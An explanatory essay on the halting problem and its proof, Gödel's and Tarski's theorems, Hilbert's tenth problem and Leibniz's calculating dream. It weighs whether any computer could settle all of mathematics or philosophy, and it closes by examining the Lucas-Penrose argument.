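# The Halting Problem and the Limits of Machine Knowledge: Could a Computer Settle All of Mathematics and Philosophy?

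## What the halting problem is and how it is proved unsolvable

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every computer program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. It is easy to tell that a program that adds two numbers stops, and that a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself does not. Other cases are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, a short program can check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program runs forever if and only if no such number exists, as Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742. A single method that solved the halting problem would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and many others.

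No general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. The proof is about a paragraph long and grew out of a paper that the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Much of the argument over whether a computer could settle all of mathematics or philosophy starts from this theorem, so its exact statement matters.

### Turing machines

Before Turing could prove that no mechanical procedure does a certain job, he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. He arrived at one by simplifying what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, describes a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of conditions,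 which modern authors call states. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. Its only possible actions are to write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state.

His first example writes 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. It starts in state 1 on a blank tape and has four rules:

| State | Action on a blank square | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 0, move right | 2 |
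| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | write 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

(The machine skips every other square because Turing kept those squares free for rough notes.)

Other machines halt, such as the adding machine described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four 1s for the 3 and five 1s for the 4, separated by a 0. It erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, goes back to erase another 1, and halts. The remaining eight 1s represent 7.

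The tape has no end, and the machine can run for as long as it needs. This makes negative results stronger, because a task that is impossible for a machine with unlimited memory and time is also impossible for any ordinary computer.

Turing then noticed that a table of rules is a string of symbols. He worked out a code that turns any table into a whole number; the four rules above become a 47-digit number that begins 313325. One machine can therefore have another machine's rules on its tape as input. Turing wrote out the complete table of a *universal* machine, which reads such a description and does whatever the described machine would do. At each step it finds the rule in the description that fits the current state and symbol, then writes down the situation that results. Every computer that runs stored software works on this principle. The fact that programs are text matters for the halting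 problem because it lets a program take the text of any program as input, including its own.

### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can compute. If it is true, the limits of Turing machines apply to every such method. The thesis is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who had independently reached an equivalent definition of computability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the requirements for such a method. It has finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, and a person could follow it with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

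The thesis is not a theorem, since one side of it is an informal idea. Turing conceded that the arguments for it must be, "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". His main argument analyzes a person calculating. Such a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter, since among infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. Everything the person does breaks down into small steps, each of which changes one symbol or shifts attention by a limited distance, and a machine can take each of those steps. For readers uneasy about "states of mind", Turing offered a second version, in which a clerk does one step at a sitting, leaves a note on how to carry on, then goes away and forgets everything, so that the note replaces the state of mind.

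The other main evidence for the thesis is that very different definitions of computability agree. Church had proposed two, one based on repeated substitution in formulas and one on functions that number theorists define step by step from simpler ones. Neither resembles a machine with a tape, yet both pick out exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. By Church's account, the logician Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he accepted it only after he saw Turing's analysis. The logician Emil Post preferred to call the thesis a "working hypothesis" that needed continual checking. Most computer scientists now accept it. The thesis in this form concerns what a person following rules can compute; whether some physical device could do more is a separate question.

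### The proof

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual modern proof in one paragraph. The proof supposes that some program can always correctly determine whether any given program will halt on a given input, and uses it to build a program that cannot exist.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever".
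2. Write a new program D. Given a text p, D runs H on the pair (p, p), which tells it whether p halts when p gets its own text as input. If the output is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", D stops at once.
3. D is a program, so it has a text. Run D on that text.
4. Suppose this run halts. Then H, which is always right, must have output "halts", and in that case D went into its loop and did not halt. Suppose instead that the run goes on forever. Then H must have output "runs forever", and in that case D stopped. Both suppositions contradict themselves.

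Given H, any programmer could write D in a few lines, so step 2 assumes nothing doubtful. Step 3 is also sound, since programmers regularly use a compiler to translate the compiler's own source code. The only remaining assumption is that H exists, so that assumption must be false.

For example, suppose H runs the given program for a million steps, then outputs "halts" if the program has stopped and "runs forever" if it hasn't. We build D from this H and run D on its own text. D begins by calling H, which runs D for a million steps. That call alone takes D at least a million steps, so D cannot stop within the million steps that H checks. H therefore outputs "runs forever", and D then stops. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because we can build a new D from the new H. A more sophisticated H also fails, either by giving a wrong output or by never finishing.

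The same proof also fits into a table. List all programs as P1, P2, P3 and so on, which is possible because programs are finite texts and one can sort them by length and then alphabetically. Each row shows what one program does when it gets the text of each program as input. The entries here are invented:

| | text of P1 | text of P2 | text of P3 | text of P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | runs on | halts | halts |
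| P2 | runs on | **runs on** | halts | runs on |
| P3 | halts | halts | **halts** | runs on |
| P4 | runs on | halts | runs on | **runs on** |
| D | runs on | halts | runs on | halts |

D's row is the bold diagonal with every entry reversed, so it differs from P1's row in the first column, from P2's in the second, and from every other program's row somewhere. Since the list contains all programs, D is not a program. The reversed row exists as a pattern whether or not H does, but if H existed, some program would behave according to that pattern. No program does, so H cannot exist. The method goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends unsolvability from halting to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

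### Who proved it

Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the halting theorem or the word "halt", although textbooks credit the theorem to it. Turing was interested in numbers such as π, whose digits never end, so the machines he wanted were those that print digits forever. He called these machines circle-free and proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free.

Turing used a diagonal argument. He worried that the plain version, which reverses digits, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he used a machine that copies digits instead. It tests the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, keeps those that describe circle-free machines, and copies the first digit printed by the first such machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. If the test worked, this copying machine would print forever, so it would be circle-free and would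 eventually reach its own number. It would then have to work out the digit it was about to write, and its instructions would lead it back to the same place. It would never print again, so it would not be circle-free, which is a contradiction.

From this Turing derived that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. This "printing problem" is equivalent to the halting problem. A question about halting becomes a question about printing if the program is changed to print a special symbol just before it stops, and a question about printing becomes a question about halting if the program is changed to stop when it prints the symbol. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) proves in detail that circle-freeness is strictly harder, since it would remain undecidable even with a device that answered every halting question correctly.

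The modern version of the halting problem came from others. According to Petzold's *Turing and the Halting Problem* (2007), the American logician Stephen Kleene, in lectures from 1941, recast Turing's machines as ones that ought to stop. Kleene's 1952 textbook states the theorem and gives the self-referential proof. The name comes from Martin Davis, who introduced "the halting problem" in *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958) and thought he had probably used the phrase in lectures in 1952. Lucas found it in print a year before Davis's book, in a text by Hartley Rogers, who had Davis's manuscript and wrongly attributed the phrase to Turing.

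Lucas concludes that crediting Turing with the theorem is a mistake. Hamkins and Nenu, however, think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" it, since the step from printing to halting is so small. Their reading seems better, and a recollection by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey supports it a little. Strachey wrote in 1965 that in a railway carriage in 1953 Turing had given him a proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will finish, but that he had promptly forgotten the details.

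### Decidable and semi-decidable

A class of questions is *decidable* when one program answers every question in it correctly and always finishes. The class of questions asking whether a whole number is prime is decidable, but the class asking whether a program halts on a given input is not.

A class of questions is *semi-decidable* when one program confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Halting is semi-decidable because a universal machine can run any program and answer "yes" if it halts. If the program is still running after a billion steps, we know only that it didn't halt within those steps.

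Running a program can sometimes also show that it will never halt. If the same complete situation (tape contents, head position and state) comes up twice in a run, the machine will loop forever, because each situation determines the next. A program that keeps a record of past situations can detect this. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the whole difficulty therefore lies with programs that run forever without repeating a situation. The Goldbach search is one of these if the conjecture is true, since it keeps moving on to larger numbers.

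If the "yes" cases of a class of questions are semi-decidable and the "no" cases are too, then the class is decidable. A program can decide any question in the class by alternating between the steps of two other programs, one that confirms "yes" answers and one that confirms "no" answers. Every question has one answer or the other, so one of the two must finish. The "yes" cases of halting are semi-decidable. If the "no" cases were too, halting would be decidable, and it isn't. So no program can confirm every true statement of the form "this program never halts" without also confirming some false ones.

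### Gödel's theorem from the halting theorem

That last result gives a short proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A *formal system*, or theory, is a list of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. The usual example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true.

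A machine can list all the theorems of a formal system. A proof is a finite text, so the machine can go through all finite texts in order, check whether each is a proof, and write down the conclusion of each one that is. Turing described a machine of this kind that carries out "proof 1, proof 2, proof 3" and so on. This is far too slow to be a practical way of doing mathematics, but the machine eventually reaches every proof, which is enough to make the theorems of a formal system semi-decidable.

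Take any sound theory T that can express statements about programs and whose theorems a program can list. Suppose T proved every true statement of the form "program p never halts". Then we could decide whether any program p halts by alternately running p and searching T's theorems for "p never halts". If p halts, the run eventually ends. If it doesn't, the search eventually finds the theorem, which we can trust because T is sound. Since no procedure can decide halting, there must be a program that never halts although T cannot prove it. T cannot prove that this program halts either, since that is false, so T cannot settle the question.

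This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, restricted to sound theories. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) calls such arguments "the computer scientist's proofs" and recommends them for a first course. *Foundations* (2020) gives the underlying principle: if a theory with a computable list of axioms proved or refuted every statement, one could decide whether it proves a statement A by searching for a proof of A or of not-A. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) writes this search as a few lines of code.

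For any given T, one can even write down a program on which T fails. Let E be a program that takes a text p, searches T's theorems for the statement "p never halts on its own text", and halts if it finds it. Suppose E runs on its own text. If T proved that this run never halts, E would find the statement and halt, and T would have proved a falsehood. So T doesn't prove it. E's search therefore never succeeds and E never halts, so the statement that T cannot prove is true.

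J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that the theorem requires only that the theory be consistent, not that it be sound. The theory must also contain a modest amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete, meaning that its axioms prove or refute every statement in its language, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers. "Unprovable" always means unprovable in some particular system. If "E never halts on its own text" is added to T as a new axiom, the enlarged theory proves it in one line, but the enlarged theory is still a formal system and so has its own version of E.

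Gödel's second theorem follows from a similar argument. T can prove what each step of a finite computation does. So if T proved that E never halts on its own text, E would find the proof and halt, T would also prove that E halts, and T would be inconsistent. If T includes slightly more arithmetic, this argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then E never halts on its own text". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that E never halts on its own text, which a consistent T cannot do. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

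### The decision problem

"Entscheidungsproblem", the German word in Turing's title, means "decision problem". David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in a 1928 textbook and called it the main problem of mathematical logic. They asked for a procedure that takes any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is") and determines, in finitely many operations, whether the formula is valid, meaning true however its non-logical symbols are interpreted. Gödel showed in his 1929 dissertation that the valid formulas are exactly the provable ones, so the problem is equivalent to finding a procedure that determines whether a formula is provable. A conjecture follows from finitely many axioms exactly when the formula "these axioms imply this conjecture" is valid, so a solution would have gone a long way towards fulfilling the hope, held by Leibniz and later by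 Hilbert, of settling disputes by calculation.

Optimism was reasonable in 1928 because logicians already had decision procedures for parts of the system, such as the part whose predicates apply to only one thing at a time ("x is even", but not "x is less than y"). Gödel's theorem of 1931 did not end the hope. Even if some statements are neither provable nor refutable in a system, a machine might still sort all statements into the provable, the refutable and the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* quotes Max Newman, whose Cambridge lectures had introduced Turing to the problem, on this point.

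Church proved in 1936 that there is no general method for deciding whether a formula is provable, and Turing proved it independently a few months later. For each machine M, Turing constructs a formula which states, in effect, that if a machine starts on a blank tape and obeys M's rules, a 0 appears somewhere on the tape. If M does print a 0, one can prove the formula by following the run step by step. If the formula is provable, it is true, so M prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also decide which machines ever print a 0, and no method can do that. Listing proofs in order will still turn up a proof of any formula that has one, but there is no general way to know when to stop looking.

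Undecidability also arises in mathematics that doesn't appear to involve programs. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a process that determines whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, in any number of unknowns, has a whole-number solution. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, recount how in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such process exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The four showed that for every program one can write an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. Koymans and Pagano extended the negative answer to every infinite number system that can be generated from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying. They report that number theorists widely believe a general method does exist for equations in only two unknowns.

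## The argument that no machine could settle everything

The hope for a method that would settle every question is much older than the computer. Its best-known advocates were Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wanted it to cover all human knowledge, and David Hilbert, who sought one for mathematics.

### Leibniz and "Let us calculate"

Leibniz (1646–1716), a German philosopher and mathematician, asked why mathematicians agree so much more often than other scholars. In *The True Method*, a manuscript that probably dates from 1677, he answered that anyone who doubts a theorem can test it with ink and paper, whereas experiments in physics are expensive and experiments in metaphysics are impossible.

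He adds that mathematicians run these tests on written characters, not on the things themselves. Nobody checks that 1677 times 365 is 612,105 by counting out 365 heaps of 1677 stones. One quick check on paper is casting out nines, which means adding up a number's digits until a single digit remains. This gives 3 for 1677 and 5 for 365. Their product, 15, reduces to 6, and so does 612,105.

Leibniz concluded that if characters could express every thought as exactly as numerals express numbers, reasoning about any subject would be a kind of calculation that anyone could check by repeating it. To a doubter he would say, "Let us calculate, Sir". In his 1685 description of the scene, as quoted by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, the parties calculate "without further ado, to see who is right". His own work shows why repeating a calculation matters. Wolfram's *Dropping In on Gottfried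 Leibniz* (2013) describes a page of notes on which Leibniz wrote out a continued fraction in full and still got the arithmetic wrong.

Martin Davis, who gave the halting problem its name, begins his history of the computer, *Engines of Logic*, with Leibniz's project. He divides it into three parts: an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, a symbol for each of its key notions, and rules of deduction that work by manipulating the symbols. Leibniz thought that a few capable people in an academy could do much of this within some years. *Hubert Dreyfus, Raymond Smullyan y el sueño de Leibniz* (Camacho, 2018) gives an example of such symbols from 1679. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human being" is their product, 6, and factoring 6 gives back the definition.

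Leibniz claimed less than his famous line suggests. He always added the condition "insofar as can be done by reasoning, in accordance with the given facts". His method would find only the most probable answer when the facts were too few for certainty.

Formal systems have achieved much of what Leibniz imagined, since a machine that lists proofs will eventually prove everything that can be proved from the axioms. But Leibniz also promised that calculation would "soon settle the matter", and the theorems of the 1930s rule that out. If a statement has no proof, the machine goes on listing other proofs forever. His condition about given facts doesn't help either, because a program's text and input already determine whether it halts, without any further experiment.

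*The True Method* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, calls his plans for law and politics "too ambitious" on the separate ground that nobody can write laws that cover every possible future.

### Hilbert's confidence

In a lecture in Paris in 1900, Hilbert declared that there is no *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know") in mathematics. He repeated this in Königsberg in 1930, with the slogan "We must know, We will know". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of his circle expected a solution to the decision problem to reach very far. Heinrich Behmann called it a "philosophers' stone" in 1921 and imagined that mathematicians could then hand over the proving of theorems to "mathematical laborers". Moses Schönfinkel described the decision problem as the problem of "solving all problems", including those outside mathematics. He thought the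 rest would be easy once mathematics was done, since "the world is written in mathematical characters".

Others doubted that such a method could exist, and some were glad of it. G. H. Hardy said in 1928 that with a mechanical set of rules for all mathematical problems "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". John von Neumann also expected that there was no general method, but admitted in 1927 that he had no idea how to prove it. Church and Turing proved it in 1936.

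### Smullyan's chapter

The American logician Raymond Smullyan, who had studied under Church, connected these theorems with Leibniz in his puzzle book *The Lady or the Tiger?* (1982). By Camacho's account, its last chapter, "Leibniz's Dream", explains why nobody can build a machine that solves all mathematical problems or, by extension, one that ends the disputes of philosophers.

A puzzle that Smullyan gave in an interview with Simply Charly illustrates the idea. In a certain country, every inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. A logician whose proofs are always correct visits, and an inhabitant tells him, "You can never prove that I am truthful." Suppose the inhabitant is a liar. Then his statement is false, so the logician can prove that he is truthful. But the logician's proofs are always correct, so the inhabitant must be truthful, which is a contradiction. The inhabitant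 is therefore truthful, and the logician can never prove it. The logician also cannot prove that his own proofs are always correct, because he could then use this reasoning to prove that the inhabitant is truthful.

In the book, Smullyan replaces the logician with numbered machines. Camacho explains that the problem arises with a machine that reports on the output of all machines, including itself. But Smullyan wrote that, strictly speaking, one can neither prove nor refute that Leibniz's hope is feasible, because Leibniz never stated it exactly.

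### The argument in five steps

The limit view therefore needs an exact target. The usual one is *machine omniscience*, the supposed ability of one computer to answer correctly every well-posed question in a field. With "settle" in that sense, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever a computer can do, some Turing machine can do.
2. Whether a given program halts on a given input is a mathematical question.
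3. No Turing machine answers all questions of that kind correctly.
4. Therefore no computer can settle all of mathematics.
5. Philosophy contains mathematics, or has questions at least as hard. Therefore no computer can settle all of philosophy.

Rejecting step 1 would require a computer that can do something no Turing machine can do, and today's AI systems can't. A neural network produces its output through a long series of arithmetical operations, and a Turing machine can carry out every one of them, though slowly. Learning doesn't change this, because whatever a system has learned by a given moment is finite data that could be written into a Turing machine's rules. Random choices don't help either, because a program that gave the right answer however its coin flips came out would also give it if every flip came up heads, so it wouldn't need the coins. The serious objections to step 1 concern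 either the finite memory of real computers or devices more powerful than Turing machines, which nobody has built.

Step 3 is the halting theorem, so rejecting it means finding a mistake in the proof. The theorem also implies that any program that tries to predict halting must fail on infinitely many cases. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of those cases with the correct answers, and the repaired program would never fail.

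Step 4 follows from the first three steps if "settle" is used in its strict sense. People who reject step 4 usually use a looser sense, for example by allowing a different machine for each question, or a machine that may guess and later correct itself.

### Goldbach's conjecture as a halting question

Step 2 may seem doubtful, since whether a piece of software stops sounds more like a matter for engineers than for mathematicians. But many famous conjectures are halting questions. The search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, takes only a few lines in the programming language Python:

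```
def is_prime(k):
    return k > 1 and all(k % d != 0 for d in range(2, k))

def is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    return any(is_prime(a) and is_prime(n - a) for a in range(2, n))

n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
```

The first function tests whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor. The second tries every way of splitting n into two parts, looking for a split in which both are prime. The last three lines start at 4 and move to the next even number as long as the current one has such a split. The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7 and so on, and stops only at an even number that is not the sum of two primes.

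Suppose that H, the halting predictor that the proof shows cannot exist, did exist, and that we gave it a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards in order and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If H output "runs forever", there would be no such number, and Goldbach's conjecture would be true. If H output "halts", the conjecture would be false, and we could find the exception by running the program, knowing that it would eventually stop. Either way H would finish in a finite time, although the conjecture is about infinitely many numbers. Running the program without H could refute the conjecture but not prove it.

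A similar program for Fermat's Last Theorem searches for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and n greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never stops.

Step 2 also requires the reverse, that every halting question is a question of mathematics. A run that halts is a finite series of situations. One can code the series as a single number, much as Turing coded his tables of rules. Checking whether a number codes such a run takes only arithmetic, so "program p halts" means that some whole number has a certain arithmetical property.

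### Hilbert's tenth problem

That property can be simple, because for every program there is a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts. This theorem answered the tenth problem on Hilbert's list of 1900. It depends on the ability of such equations to describe sets of numbers. For instance, a number x is composite exactly when (y + 2)(z + 2) = x has a solution in whole numbers y and z from 0 upwards, and x is not a power of 2 exactly when (2y + 3)z = x has one.

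Davis, Putnam and Robinson showed in 1961 that equations can describe the halting of any program if unknowns may also appear as exponents. In 1970 Matiyasevich completed the remaining step, replacing the exponents with ordinary polynomials, by using the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), which grow exponentially.

There is therefore a particular polynomial equation that has a solution if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If ZFC is consistent, there is also an equation that has no solution, although ZFC cannot prove that it has none. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that anyone can check a proposed solution by putting in the numbers, but no amount of searching can establish that there is none.

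Given Matiyasevich's theorem, anyone who rejects step 2 would have to hold either that some questions about whole-number equations are not mathematics, or that "this equation has no solution" is neither true nor false until someone proves or refutes it. Intuitionists, who identify mathematical truth with proof, take the second view, but most mathematicians do not.

### Questions harder than halting

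Arithmetic also contains questions that a halting predictor would not be enough to answer. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, which means that there is such a pair above every number N. A program cannot simply search for a counterexample, because confirming that some N has no pair above it would mean checking every larger number.

A machine that prints a 1 whenever it finds a new pair will print forever if and only if the conjecture is true. The conjecture is therefore true exactly when this machine is circle-free. A device that answered every halting question would still be unable to answer some questions about whether a machine is circle-free.

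Statements of arithmetic fall into levels according to how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in them:

| Form of the statement | Example from number theory or programming |
|---|---|
| For every x, a test succeeds | Goldbach's conjecture; "p never halts" |
| For every x there is a y such that a test succeeds | The twin prime conjecture; "p halts on every input" |
| There is an x such that for every y there is a z such that a test succeeds | "p halts on all but finitely many inputs" |

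The levels continue without end. Each contains questions that no program could decide, even with a device that answered every question on the levels below. The diagonal argument proves this too, when applied to programs that can consult the device.

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved a theorem that covers all the levels together: no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Each statement has a code number, so a formula about numbers can be about statements. Suppose there were a formula that picked out the true ones, and that all formulas with one blank for a number were listed. Then "putting the number __ into the blank of formula number __ gives a statement that is not true" could also be written as a formula of arithmetic. It counts as having one blank because the same number goes into both gaps, so it would be on the list, say at number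 k. Putting k into it would give a statement that is true exactly if it is not true, which is impossible.

Unlike arithmetical truth, halting can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, "there is a number that codes a halting run of p". Provability in a theory T can be defined in the same way. In the Simply Charly interview, Smullyan concludes from this that truth and provability cannot coincide, which gives another proof of Gödel's theorem.

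Tarski's result rules out one way around step 1. Even if some future device used physics nobody knows yet to answer every halting question, it could not settle every question in arithmetic.

### From mathematics to philosophy

There are two arguments for step 5. The first is that philosophy contains mathematical questions. Logic belongs to both subjects, and anyone can build a halting question into a question about something else. Suppose a man promises to repay a debt on the day a certain program halts. Whether he will ever have a duty to pay is a moral question, but nobody can answer it without knowing whether the program halts. A machine that could answer every question about duties would therefore solve the halting problem.

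The other version of the argument is that philosophy is harder than arithmetic. If no machine can settle arithmetic, where the questions are exact, it seems unlikely that one could settle ethics or metaphysics, where people disagree even about what would count as an answer. This makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it, because a subject can be harder for people without being undecidable.

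Schönfinkel had made a similar connection in the opposite direction. He thought that settling mathematics would make it easy to settle everything else. Anyone who rejects step 5 has to hold that genuine philosophical questions never depend on facts about halting. Camacho comes close to this view when he calls the undecidable statements rather trivial for Leibniz's purposes, and Smullyan himself told Simply Charly that he saw no applications of Gödel's discoveries to philosophy.

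### The argument in 2026

In one of the more careful recent statements of the argument, Zhang writes that the limits apply to any AI that runs on algorithms and that more computing power cannot remove them, but that they "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". Zhang asks whether undecidable problems could form the basis of ciphers that AI cannot break. These problems don't provide such ciphers directly. The paper's sample cipher uses a finite problem, which is decidable, so its security depends on the ordinary assumption that the problem takes too long to solve.

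Popular writers connect the theorems with the AI industry. Harper (2026), in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, asks what Gödel's work means for an AI boom that rests largely on the assumption that intelligence is "a scaling problem". The theorems show that no amount of scaling produces a machine that can prove every truth of arithmetic, but a company can sell a very capable system without that ability. Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) approaches the halting problem through the spread of AI coding agents and the question of whether programming can ever be completely automated.

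Headlines make bolder claims. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence"), a Ukrainian news item from September, relays an article from the science site Futura on why "AI will never surpass us". According to the item, the halting theorem refutes the "technological singularity", which it describes as the idea that machines teaching themselves will eventually solve every problem. The theorem does refute that idea if "every problem" is meant literally. But many people who expect a singularity mean only that machines will become far more capable than humans, and all five steps of the argument could be true even if that happened.

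The argument's conclusion, that no machine can settle everything, is only about machines. To infer from it that AI will never surpass us, one must also assume that people can settle some question that no machine can, and the theorems of Turing, Gödel and Tarski do not establish that.

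## The view that the limit binds machines but not human minds

Some writers argue that Gödel's theorem shows that people are free of the limits that bind machines, because for every machine that does mathematics there is a truth that the machine can never establish but that we can recognise. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published this argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published a version about halting in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument works, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle.

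### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, starts from the premise that a machine has only a definite number of kinds of operation and a definite number of built-in assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, everything the machine can assert is a theorem of a formal system. Lucas argues that this holds even if the machine makes random choices, as long as it chooses only among steps the rules allow.

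By Gödel's theorem, such a system, if consistent, cannot prove a certain true formula, known as its Gödel sentence. The machine can therefore never produce this formula as a truth, but Lucas holds that any rational being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true. He concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, moves first by specifying a machine. If it lists the theorems of ZFC, Lucas can answer with the statement that ZFC is consistent, which the machine cannot prove. The mechanist may add this statement as an axiom, but the new machine cannot prove that its own enlarged theory is consistent. The mechanist may then build a machine that keeps adding such statements forever. Lucas replies that some finite rule must generate them, so Gödel's method also applies to the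 machine that contains the rule.

Turing remarked in 1950 that such a victory is only a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas accepts that machines are better than minds in some respects and claims only that the two differ. If every machine fails at something a mind can do, however trivial, then no machine does everything a mind does.

Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. Gödel's theorem gave him "something more", a formula that is true as well as unprovable. Penrose found a way to get such a truth from the halting problem.

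### Penrose's halting version

Penrose presented his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) recalls that his views had been close to strong AI until he sat in on a logic course as a graduate student in Cambridge in 1952–53. Gödel's theorem convinced him that human understanding goes beyond computation. He still wanted a scientific account of the mind, so he concluded that physics must contain something that no computer can simulate.

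The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, gives an exact statement of the theorem that Penrose uses. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let C_q(n) be the run of program q on input n. Let A be a program that takes (q, n) as input and halts only when it has shown that C_q(n) never halts. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that if A halts on (q, n), then C_q(n) never halts.

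1. Give A the same number twice. Its run on (n, n) depends only on n, so we can treat it as a program with one input.
2. That program is on the list of all programs. Call its number k. For every n, C_k(n) is then the same computation as A's run on (n, n).
3. Now let n be k itself. C_k(k) is the same computation as A's run on (k, k).
4. Suppose this computation halts. Then A has halted on (k, k), and since A is sound, C_k(k) never halts. That contradicts the supposition.
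5. So C_k(k) never halts. A's run on (k, k) never halts either, because it is the same computation, which means that A never shows that C_k(k) runs forever.

For example, let A simulate C_q(n), record each complete state of the computation, and halt if a state repeats. This A is sound, because a repeated state means an endless loop. On (k, k), A simulates a copy of its own run, which simulates another copy, and so on. Its record keeps growing and no state ever repeats. We know that the run will go on forever, but A never halts to signal this.

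The computation C_k(k) is the program E from the short proof of Gödel's theorem, with A in place of the search through theorems. Penrose's new step is to let A stand for the human mind:

1. Suppose that A halts on exactly those never-halting computations that human mathematicians could show never halt.
2. A is sound, because correct mathematical reasoning does not lead to falsehoods.
3. We can know what A is, and know that it is sound.
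4. So we can show that C_k(k) never halts.
5. A cannot show this, so A does not match us after all.

Penrose himself concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm. The word "knowably" is essential because the derivation proves only that C_k(k) runs forever *if* A is sound. Step 3 is needed to remove that condition.

### Do we know that we are sound?

A machine can also prove the conditional statement. The proof of Gödel's second theorem showed that a formal system can do so for its own Gödel sentence, so proving the conditional gives us no advantage. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. An AI researcher who reviewed Penrose's first book turned it into a dialogue, which he recalled in a mailing-list posting, *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*. In it, a computer program offers to prove Gödel's theorem for any suitable system and to adopt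 any formalization of arithmetic that Penrose likes, provided that Penrose supplies the confidence that it is consistent.

This objection also affects Lucas's game. Lucas can win a round only if he knows that the mechanist's machine is consistent. But whether a formal system is consistent is a halting question, since a program can search the system's theorems for a contradiction and stop if it finds one. To win every round, Lucas would need to recognise every consistent system, which no machine can do. He would have to assume that people have a power machines lack, which is what the game was meant to prove.

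Lucas answers that a machine that models a consistent mind must be consistent, and that we may assert our own consistency. He admits that we cannot prove it formally, but argues that thinking would be impossible without assuming it and that we are resolved to remove any contradiction we find. But this resolve doesn't help with contradictions that nobody has found. Lucas himself mentions that the natural, informal way of reasoning about sets turned out to be inconsistent.

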